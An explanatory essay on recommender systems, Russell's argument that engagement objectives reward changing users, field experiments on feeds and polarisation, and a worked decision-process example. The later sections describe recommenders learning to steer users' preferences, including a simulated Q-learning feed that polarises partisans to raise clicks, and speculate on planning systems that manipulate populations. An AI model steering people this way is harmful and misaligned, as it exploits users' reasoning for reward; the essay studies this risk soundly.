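# What an AI system that could plan over human psychology could do to populations, compared with today's recommenders

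## What recommenders do today and what a planning system would add

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the items (posts, videos, songs, products) that a person sees. Amazon launched the first widely known large one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed soon after. Both used a rule close to "customers who bought this also bought that". Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s. Arvind Narayanan recounts this history in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and estimates that people now spend several hours a day on such feeds on average. Most of the feeds rank items by predicted engagement, which means measured activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.

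Some AI researchers worry about what would happen if a general optimiser took over the role of today's recommenders. A general optimiser is a far more capable system that can pursue a given objective across many kinds of task, using whatever actions are available to it. Such a system might try to change a person's beliefs and habits to reach its objective, and might work out over weeks how to do so. Whether today's feeds already do a crude version of this is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how a feed works.

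### How a feed gets its order

X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026). The code's README, which X (2026) updated in May, describes what happens when someone opens the app.

The server first fetches the user's recent history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow. Then it gathers candidate posts, some of them from a store of recent posts by followed accounts. To find the rest, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the posts whose numbers best match the user's become candidates. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts. Narayanan writes that, on large platforms in general, this stage leaves a few hundred candidates.

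A larger network now estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. They include clicking, watching the video, lingering, liking and replying, and also muting, blocking and reporting. The system combines the estimates into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The system makes a correction to keep one author from filling the screen, then shows the posts with the highest scores. Other platforms work in much the same way and differ mainly in what they count. YouTube, for example, ranks by expected watch time.

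A small example shows how little the method requires. X's README lists the actions without their weights, but in 2023 Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a set of weights in the README for Twitter's ranker. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. A reply that the post's author answered counted as 75, but the example leaves out that action. The table below gives invented model predictions for one user and three posts, scaled up to 10,000 showings to avoid long decimals.

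| Post | Likes | Reposts | Replies | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 90 | 2 | 4 | 155 | 51 |
| An explainer on a new law | 50 | 15 | 2 | 94 | 42 |
| A provocative political claim | 20 | 5 | 12 | 339 | 27 |

With the 2023 weight for replies, the political claim ranks first, even though it is the post the user is least likely to like. If a reply counts for no more than a repost, the claim ranks last. In a real case of this kind, Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like in 2018, in a formula meant to favour posts from friends and family. By 2019 the company had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. It kept a high weight on comments, which Narayanan thinks probably helped divisive posts again.

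The calculation has no term for anger, curiosity or belief. The political claim scores well because people with similar histories replied to similar posts, and because an engineer chose the number 27. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that a person is to such an algorithm "simply a click history", perhaps the last hundred or thousand interactions.

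A ranker can contain traces of a person's character without any component that represents what the person thinks or feels. Some Netflix users complained that the company was tailoring film thumbnails to their race. Netflix replied that it does not ask for race. Narayanan points out that both could be right, since the software can reconstruct something close to race from patterns in viewing records.

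### Policy, horizon and planning

A few terms from AI research make it possible to say what a stronger system would do differently. A *policy* is a rule that says which action a system takes in each situation; for a feed, it maps a user's history to the next item. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and reward, often over sequences of actions. In the standard formulation, which Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, summarises, the designer supplies a reward and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

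r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor sets the *horizon*, which is how far ahead the consequences lie that the objective counts. At γ = 0.99 a click ten steps from now is worth about 0.90 of a click now, and at γ = 0.9 about 0.35. At γ = 0 it is worth nothing, and the system is *myopic*: it optimises only the immediate result of each action.

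*Planning* means comparing possible sequences of actions by their predicted consequences before acting. A policy can favour actions whose benefits come late without planning, because training has built in that preference. A planner compares actions when it has to choose, so it can handle situations that were absent from its training, provided its predictions still hold there. A planner that acts on people gets those predictions from a *user model*, a learned predictor of how a person will respond to what a system shows or says. X's ranking network is already a narrow user model, since it predicts fifteen responses to a post. It does not predict how seeing one kind of post every day for a month would change the *user state*, which is the beliefs, tastes, moods and habits that affect the person's next response.

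### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing someone's mind or conduct. Rational persuasion does this by giving reasons the person can inspect, as when a doctor goes through trial results with a patient. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, for instance by deception, as when a seller invents a rival bidder.

Much everyday influence falls between the doctor and the seller. An advertisement that shows beer among laughing friends gives no reason to buy it, but it doesn't lie either. A charity may pick the true story that will upset its readers most. People who agree on the definition still disagree about whether these cases are manipulation. They also disagree about intent. Some hold that a manipulator must mean to bypass the other person's judgement, while others think it is enough that the influence does so.

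The second disagreement has practical consequences for feeds, because platforms learn mostly from swipes and viewing time, which Narayanan describes as automatic reactions rather than considered choices. He imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots because the expert does not look like one, then lingers on an angry video that she later regrets watching. A feed that learns from her lingering manipulates her if bypassing judgement is enough to count as manipulation, but probably does not if manipulation requires intent. Russell uses the word without requiring intent. He told the World Economic Forum podcast that he regards polarisation as a by-product that the companies did not set out to cause.

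A *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants caused by what a system shows or says, is not necessarily manipulation either. Newborns lack the preferences of adults and acquire them largely from the people around them, as Russell notes in *If We Succeed*. Propaganda also works because preferences can be changed. Whether a shift is manipulation depends on how it comes about, and a record of clicks before and after gives little evidence of that.

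### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage reproduced in Bradley Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, Russell warns that content-selection algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but "directly influence billions of people". Designers typically set them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell says that changing people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict achieves this better than finding what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so users could drift towards the extremes without anyone intending it.

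In the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, Stuart Russell said that social media algorithms have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history (New Statesman, 2021). *Social media*, an article in the trade magazine Computing, reports him as saying that present algorithms do not even know that humans have minds, and that more sophisticated ones "could be far more effective in their manipulations".

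The argument rests on four premises:

1. Present recommenders already change people, over and above matching items to the tastes people have.
2. The objective rewards such change.
3. A more able system would find more effective ways to bring it about.
4. The system reaches enough people for the effects to matter.

Any one of them could fail while the others stood, so the sections below test them one by one. They do not start level.

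The reach of today's recommenders is the least disputed point. According to Narayanan, Google alone promotes its Discover feed to more than three billion mobile users. But influence over what people see is still some way from power over what they conclude, and the comparison with dictators overlooks this difference.

Russell states the first premise more cautiously in some places than in others. The book presents the mechanism as fact. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) rests the claim on "theoretical analysis and simulations" and says that outsiders cannot run the large experiments needed to test it because the companies keep their data to themselves. On the podcast he called the evidence from available data sets suggestive but "not conclusive". CITRIS, a University of California research institute, made a stronger claim in its summary of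 a Berkeley-led study on which Russell worked, writing that certain recommenders "try to manipulate" preferences and moods. The testimony is the better guide. There is also reason to doubt that recommenders currently get most of their clicks through manipulation. Showing people what they would already click on produces an immediate gain that is easy to measure. Any gain from changing their tastes comes later, and a learning algorithm would have to detect it in very noisy data. Experiments that change people's feeds test this more directly than the theory does.

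The second premise depends on how far ahead the algorithm optimises. Russell told the podcast that feed algorithms learn a policy to maximise the *long-term* rate of clicking. X's README and Narayanan's essay describe something closer to a short-sighted system, in which each score concerns only what the user will do now with the post being ranked. Such a ranker can still change people, but it doesn't score a post higher for changing them.

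Counting the company as part of the system resolves part of the conflict. Engineers try a change on a random group of users and keep it if those users open the app more often than a control group. Facebook once trained a model to demote posts that surveyed users had rated "bad for the world". The model reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. This selection favours whatever brings people back over days or weeks, even if the ranker itself optimises only for the next click. Some companies have also experimented with reinforcement learning over longer horizons. A separate formal literature covers how far a long-term objective rewards changing the user.

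The third premise is an extrapolation, and the strongest reason to be cautious about it is how present systems perform. On most platforms a user engages with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts; on TikTok the figure is a little over 5 per cent. Narayanan attributes this to people rather than the algorithms, writing that people "are just not that predictable". If he is right about the cause, a more capable system would soon reach the same limit. But people may look unpredictable because a click history describes them poorly, in which case a better description would improve predictions considerably. The engagement figures are compatible with both explanations.

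The conclusion about future systems does not depend on the first premise. Even if a feed is too weak to change anyone, a stronger system in the same position might change people.

### Five things a stronger system could gain

"More intelligent" is too vague to test. Russell warns against a single scale of machine intelligence. A search engine, for example, remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse. A stronger system running the feed could gain five separate abilities, and it might not gain them all at once. The ranking pipeline and its reach are observed today, and some of these abilities already exist in game-playing programs and chatbots. It is conjecture that a single system that combined the abilities and used them on a population would have great power over people.

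Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but Narayanan reports that their expertise goes into app design and very little of it enters the recommendation algorithms. This leaves room for a better model of the user. A system that represented moods and beliefs could distinguish someone who lingers on a video about cancer out of curiosity from someone who has just been diagnosed with it, and could predict how each would respond to a message that nobody had ever seen. Russell told the World Economic Forum podcast that algorithms with knowledge of human psychology and its "different susceptibilities" could be much more effective, though he offered this as an expectation and cited no measurement.

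A planning system could work over a longer horizon than today's recommenders, whose slow effects are hard for platforms to measure. Facebook learned from an unusually long experiment that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Six-month tests are usually too slow to be useful, though, because the company makes many other changes in the meantime. A system that could predict slow effects would not have to wait for them, but it would pursue them only if its developer chose an objective that counted them.

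**Search over sequences.** X's network is designed to score each candidate post independently of the others. Apart from adjustments such as the correction for repeated authors, the ranking doesn't consider the feed as a whole. A planner would choose the tenth item based on the first nine and the likely reactions to them. The number of possible feeds grows fast with length, and 300 candidates can fill ten places in about 5 × 10²⁴ ways. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, handled a far larger number of possibilities by using neural networks to choose which sequences of moves to explore. But the rules of Go determine exactly how each move changes the board, and nobody has an equally accurate simulator of a person.

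A recommender can only choose among things that people and advertisers have posted, so it cannot influence a given person if no existing post would. A system that writes its own material doesn't have this limit. If it can also converse, it can ask what the person thinks and answer their objections, which gives it far more information than a click. Chatbots already write and converse. In his Senate testimony, Russell suggests that a language model may try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax, depending on how each conversation has gone. How much such conversations change minds, and for how long, is an empirical question.

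**Coordination across users.** X's pipeline answers each request for a feed separately. What one user sees affects another mainly because people reshare posts and because the same model is trained on everyone's behaviour. A coordinating system could choose who sees a claim first, so that others then hear it from friends they trust. Small changes in visibility may have large effects. In Narayanan's simulation, making a post 10 per cent less visible hardly altered how far it spread, while a 20 per cent cut reduced its reach tenfold. The same essay gives a reason to doubt that anyone could steer the process. In two runs with the same network and the same sharing habits, a post reached different parts of the network by chance alone, and the best model in a 2016 study of Twitter explained no more than half the variation in how often people retweeted a post. Coordination would be worthwhile only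 if a planner could predict how posts spread far better than that, or correct their spread while it was still under way.

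## What changing a feed does to people

Researchers can test Russell's first premise, that present recommenders already change people, by giving a random group of users a different feed and later comparing them with users whose feed stayed the same. Because chance decides who gets which feed, a difference between large groups is probably an effect of the feed. Most of the experiments so far took place in the United States and asked about politics. Many measured *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards the other political party, usually with a "feeling thermometer" on which a person rates a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

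### The 2020 election studies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the best-known experiments with outside academics during the 2020 presidential election. One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the ranked feed of a random group of consenting users with a chronological one, newest posts first, for three months.

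Switching people from Facebook's ranked feed to a chronological one changed what they saw a good deal. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the research team's own summary, political content rose by 15.2 per cent and posts with uncivil content fell by 43 per cent. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8 per cent, though from a base of only 2.6 per cent of the feed. Participants on the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time per day than those who kept the ranked feed (37 per cent more than the average American user, compared with 73 per cent more). Yet the team found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

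Two companion experiments on Facebook altered the feed in other ways. One removed all reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half. Participants knew less of the news as a result, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The other reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports no measurable effect on any of the eight attitude measures the researchers had named in advance.

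Iyer also collects the researchers' own explanations. Three months may be too short. Ranking still shaped what the participants' friends saw and passed on. Politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is a small part of what they read and hear. Persuasion is also difficult, especially in a bitter election. The first two explanations suggest that feeds may matter more than the experiments could show, while the last suggests they may not matter much.

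### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranked feed while the experiment was running. They were designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election of 3 November, and the published paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using a separate set of Meta data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

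Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (equivalent to the 68.8 per cent rise from ranked to chronological). If Bagchi and colleagues are right, a considerable part of that gap came from the emergency measures and not from Facebook's usual ranking. They acknowledge that the two periods do not match exactly and that the two studies define untrustworthy content differently.

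The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shields people from misinformation, but it also limits the result on attitudes. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so 50 of its 90 days fell after the election. On at least some of those 50 days, it compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one. An ordinary ranked feed might have affected attitudes differently from a chronological one. The experiment still found large changes in what people saw and no detectable change in what they thought.

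A more general problem is that the researchers worked in partnership with the company whose product they were studying. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. The more recent experiments avoid this problem by working through the user's browser or with settings that any user can change.

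### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so testing one can't isolate the effect of any single change. On Facebook, it showed people less incivility and more untrustworthy content, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of content.

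Researchers recruited American users of X in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and social distrust. Posts with at least four of the eight signs counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered them for seven.

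The study had two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, and 1,256 people completed it. In the first, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down that exposure to them fell by 91 per cent, and participants ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group. In the second, it inserted about eleven hostile posts a day, exposure rose by 23 per cent, and participants ended up 2.48 degrees colder than the control group. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, and its abstract gives the shift as two points.

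The researchers compare the effect to about three years of the rise in American partisan hostility. Nobody knows whether the effect is as durable as this comparison makes it sound, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Short questionnaires inside the feed also found changes of around five points in anger and four in sadness on a 100-point scale, but these changes no longer appeared in the final survey.

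It is also odd that a 91 per cent cut and a 23 per cent increase had effects of about the same size. The posts that the extension added may have been unusually potent, or the estimates may be imprecise. True effects of four degrees for the cut and one degree for the increase, roughly in proportion to the change in exposure, would fall within the two intervals.

About three quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Neither experiment had a measurable effect on time spent, reposts or likes. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Based on these figures, a ranker that maximised engagement would favour political posts, including hostile ones.

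*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a much longer experiment. Researchers assigned 9,386 users either to a control group or to one of five alternative rankers, four of which were designed to reduce polarisation. A browser extension applied the rankers to Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. The project's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports that affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

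Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and by 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford reports that Stray, who led the project, said the team does not know why. Stafford guesses that X had pushed provocation so far that people stayed longer when they had a break from it.

Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that a feed's effect builds steadily over time. If the two-degree shift that Piccardi and colleagues measured after one week had recurred every week, it would have exceeded fifty degrees after six months. The comparison is rough because the Challenge used other rankers and a slightly different measure, and reached people only on their desktop browsers. But a steadily growing effect should have been far easier to see after six months than it was. A researcher's notes on *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions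 during a national election* also record no detectable change in how extreme people's positions on issues were after an eight-week redesign of their feeds.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta studies took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic feed. The researchers, who worked without X's cooperation, paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and a quarter the chronological one, so the study could test the effects of both turning the algorithm off and turning it on.

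Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of 0.12 would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

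Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed, the same index differed by only 0.017 standard deviations between those who left it and those who stayed. This group was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the null result.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that switching the algorithm off "did not reverse" its influence. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that people keep following accounts they found while using the algorithm, so they still see posts from those accounts after switching it off. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. In the group that switched it on, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account by the end, against 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also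 found that the chronological tab would contain 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts for people who had tried the algorithm than for the control group.

But no participant switched the algorithm on and later switched it off. The two experiments involved different people, and those who had chosen a chronological feed before the study were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they accept that something they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. They surveyed participants at the end of the seven weeks, so they did not observe how long the new opinions lasted afterward. It is reasonable to infer from the accounts people followed that the opinions persisted.

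The result also changes what we can conclude from the 2020 null result. Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when an algorithm is removed, and removing it on X had no effect either. Leaving a platform altogether has sometimes had political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced polarisation. They also cite one from 2020 in which deactivation slightly reduced reported net votes for Trump, though that effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

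This is the best available evidence for Russell's premise, and it supports only part of his claim. A commercial ranking algorithm changed people's opinions on current issues, but it did not change affective polarisation or the party people identified with. On average, opinions moved in one direction rather than towards both extremes. If algorithms made people more predictable by making them more extreme, as Russell proposes, we would expect movement at both ends. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, so some people who already leaned right may have moved further, but the sample was too small to settle that. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts and some of them found the posts convincing. Gauthier and colleagues note that results like theirs depend on the platform, the period and the platform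 owner's preferences.

### YouTube and radicalisation

An average can hide a few people who change drastically, and the worry about radicalisation is mainly about those few. For YouTube, much of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers record which videos the site recommends from given starting points. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes audits with conflicting results. One found that recommendations enclosed viewers in a "filter bubble" of material they already agreed with, particularly if they leaned right. Ledwich and Zaitsev examined recommendations among 800 political channels and found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral channels over radical ones. Another audit found the same, and also found that videos viewers perceived as sad gave way to happier ones along the chain of recommendations.

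Even if the audits agreed, they would show only what the site offers viewers, which may not change their attitudes. In the Meta experiments, the share of untrustworthy content rose by two thirds and attitudes did not measurably change. An audit that finds few radical recommendations is more informative than one that finds many, because a recommender can hardly radicalise people with videos it does not recommend.

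Most audits also miss the feedback loop, in which a person's clicks change the ranking and the ranking changes the next clicks. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested this loop with real people, using rankings that updated as participants made choices. When the ranking was personalised and rewarded engagement, audiences became more polarised and consumed more ideologically extreme items than under a neutral ranking. The experiment tested the two features together, so it does not show which matters more. It also measured what people consumed, and someone who reads more extreme articles because they are at the top of the list has not necessarily become more extreme.

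The evidence does not support the claim that recommenders radicalise the typical user, but we can conclude much less from it about rare cases. If a feed drew one user in a thousand into extremism, an experiment with 5,000 participants, half of them on that feed, would include two or three such people, too few to noticeably change a survey average.

### Engagement and stated values

Another way to judge a feed is to compare it with what its users say they value. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study, led by Ziv Epstein, of 715 X users. Each user completed a questionnaire based on a standard list of 19 human values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each user's algorithmic feed and in their feed of followed accounts. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts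 that matched them. Epstein's explanation is that people react more to what they disagree with, and the ranker treats those reactions as interest.

That seems to conflict with Piccardi and colleagues' finding that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. Both results can be true, because a post can offend someone's values without attacking a political party. For example, a post celebrating wealth might offend a reader who values modesty.

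The study collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the feed changed anyone. It is weak evidence against the strongest version of the first premise, because if X had already changed its users to suit its feed, their values should match the feed better than they do. But values change slowly, and people may report the values they would like to have instead of the ones they hold.

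Jason Burton, whose experiment compared engagement ranking with alternatives, argues in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* that feeds need not divide or mislead people. This claim about design leaves open how much harm present feeds do.

### What the experiments could have missed

All these field experiments lasted between ten days and six months, while many people have used the same platforms for well over a decade. Most participants in the X experiment were already on the algorithmic feed when it began, so any effects from earlier years were part of the baseline in both the treatment and control groups. The experiments recruited adults, so they did not measure the effects on people who grow up with a feed while their tastes and loyalties are still forming. In its account of the X study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current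 issues may shift quickly, while political identities take far longer than several weeks to change.

Longer studies are hard to run from outside a company. *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, describes a 28-day experiment in which people read X through an app that could block political leaders. About half the participants dropped out.

The experiments also changed the feeds of individual participants, while their friends, workmates and local journalists kept their usual ones. Participants therefore still lived among people influenced by the ordinary algorithm. If part of a feed's effect passes from person to person, it reached both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it.

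When an experiment finds "no significant effect", any effect was probably smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. With 600 people in each group and no adjustment for their earlier answers, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.03, the size found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the same design would need more than 17,000 people per group. Researchers lower these numbers by also surveying people before the experiment and adjusting for their answers.

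### Hard to move, or not yet pushed

The small effects have two plausible explanations. People's opinions may be hard to change, because people have long-standing loyalties and many other sources of information, and they scroll past most of what they see. Or opinions may be easier to change than the experiments suggest, and the effects are small because nobody has yet built a feed that selects posts for their effect on a person's opinions.

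The average effect of an ordinary feed cannot show how far a system that planned over psychology could move people. Suppose, as an invented example, that each post would move a reader's feeling towards some group slightly up or down, with an average of zero and a typical size of *s* degrees. A ranker that selects for clicks, independently of these effects, will pick ups and downs about equally often, so its average effect will be close to zero whether *s* is large or small. A ranker that could pick the post with the greatest upward effect from 300 candidates would raise that feeling by nearly 3*s* each time. If the effects simply added up, a hundred such posts would raise it by about 0.3 degrees for an *s* of 0.001 degrees, and by nearly 30 degrees for an *s* of 0.1.

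Real effects do not simply add up, and a ranker could only estimate them in advance from surveys or behaviour, with large errors. The example shows only that we can learn little about what a feed aimed at changing people could do by studying one that wasn't.

The most informative experiments are those that came closest to choosing posts for their effect on people. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts using a theory of what makes partisans hostile, and they changed hostility by two degrees in a week. X's algorithm, which was not designed to change hostility, had no effect on it over seven weeks, so selecting posts for this purpose helped. But four of the five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were also designed to reduce hostility, and they achieved very little in six months. This is evidence that people are hard to influence, at least towards liking their opponents during an election.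 It is not decisive, because those rankers followed their designers' ideas of what reduces hostility. Measuring how each person responds and adjusting the feed to match is a much stronger method.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training a ranker directly on measured changes in opinion about a harmless question, then testing it on new people for a year. None of the experiments described here did that.

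## Why long-term objectives can reward changing the user

Russell's argument also depends on the premise that a recommender's objective rewards changing people. Experiments on feeds can't settle this, because a feed may change people by accident, and an objective may reward a change that no existing feed causes. But anyone who knows the objective and how people respond can calculate which policy scores highest on it. In practice, nobody knows exactly how people respond, and training may not find the best policy.

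### The feed as a decision process

The usual framework for these calculations is a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a media feed in this form. It has five parts:

- The *state* is the system's record of the user, for example how many items of each category they clicked on in the last hour, day and week.
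- The *action* is the item, or set of items, that the system shows.
- The *reward* is a number for the outcome, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- The *discount factor* γ sets the horizon, as before.

The recorded state leaves out most of the user state. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

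Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable, θ, for the interests and opinions that the record misses. Recommending an item can now earn reward both through an immediate click and by changing θ, which affects how often the user clicks later. If γ is above 0 and some items move people into states in which they click more, the objective values those items more highly for that reason. This influence incentive arises even though the reward only counts clicks and the objective has no term for beliefs or tastes.

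### A worked example

Suppose a user has broad tastes and a system can show them two kinds of item. The user clicks on a *matched* item with probability 0.5, and the item doesn't change them. They click on a *steering* item with probability only 0.3, but with probability *p* it moves them permanently into a narrow state, where they click with probability 0.8.

Showing matched items for ever is worth

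0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

which is 5.0 at γ = 0.9. By the same formula, a user in the narrow state is worth 0.8 / (1 − γ), or 8.0. Let V be the value of showing steering items until the user moves. The first steering item earns 0.3 clicks on average. After it, the user is either in the narrow state, worth 8.0, or still has broad tastes, worth V again. With *p* = 0.2,

V = 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8.0 + 0.8 × V)

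and solving for V gives 6.2. Steering is worth more than matching, although every steering item gets fewer clicks than the matched item it replaces.

The break-even point comes from comparing the cost and benefit of one steering item. It costs 0.2 clicks now. With probability *p* it adds 0.3 clicks to every later item, which is worth 0.3γ*p* / (1 − γ). The benefit exceeds the cost when

γ > 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3*p*)

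The table below gives this threshold for several values of *p*. The last column is 1 / (1 − γ), a rough measure of how many items ahead the objective has to count.

| Chance that a steering item moves the user | Steering pays if γ is above | Horizon in items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 68 |
| 0.001 | 0.9985 | 668 |

The better a system is at finding items that move people, the less weight its objective has to put on future rewards before steering becomes the better policy. Suppose a company keeps γ at 0.7 but installs a better system, whose items move people with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. Steering is now the better policy, even though the objective has not changed.

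The example assumes that the change is permanent, which favors steering. If users in the narrow state returned to their broad tastes with a probability above about 0.19 after each item, steering would no longer increase the system's long-term reward at *p* = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. The changes in anger and sadness that Piccardi and colleagues found within people's feeds had disappeared by the final survey, so a system that could produce only changes like those would gain little from them. It would gain much more if it could create a lasting loyalty or habit.

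The example also assumes that there is a state in which the user is more likely to click. Russell claims that such states exist, because people with extreme views are more predictable in their clicks, and that feeds can move people into them. The calculation shows what follows if both claims are true, but it isn't evidence for either.

### Simulated users who polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of influence *user tampering*. They call it *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting θ. A trained recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where items had no effect on preferences.

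To test whether a learning algorithm would exploit tampering, they simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and set γ to 0.999. The simulation had five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing items and a 0.1 probability of clicking on the others. Each time the feed showed partisan users an item from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this effect on field research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

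The researchers trained the recommender by *Q-learning*, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in the long run. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing items, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. For right-wing users, it did the reverse. The centrist user could not be polarised in this simulation, and the recommender showed them centrist items. The same pattern appeared with partisan users who had not been part of its training.

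The strategy scored only slightly higher than a crude rule that picked the first ten items at random and then kept to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this as a further reason for concern, because training repeatedly settled on tampering even though a safer policy was nearly as good. A designer could therefore have given up tampering in this simulation with almost no loss in score, although the crude rule would itself have polarised users slightly by showing them a few opposing items at random.

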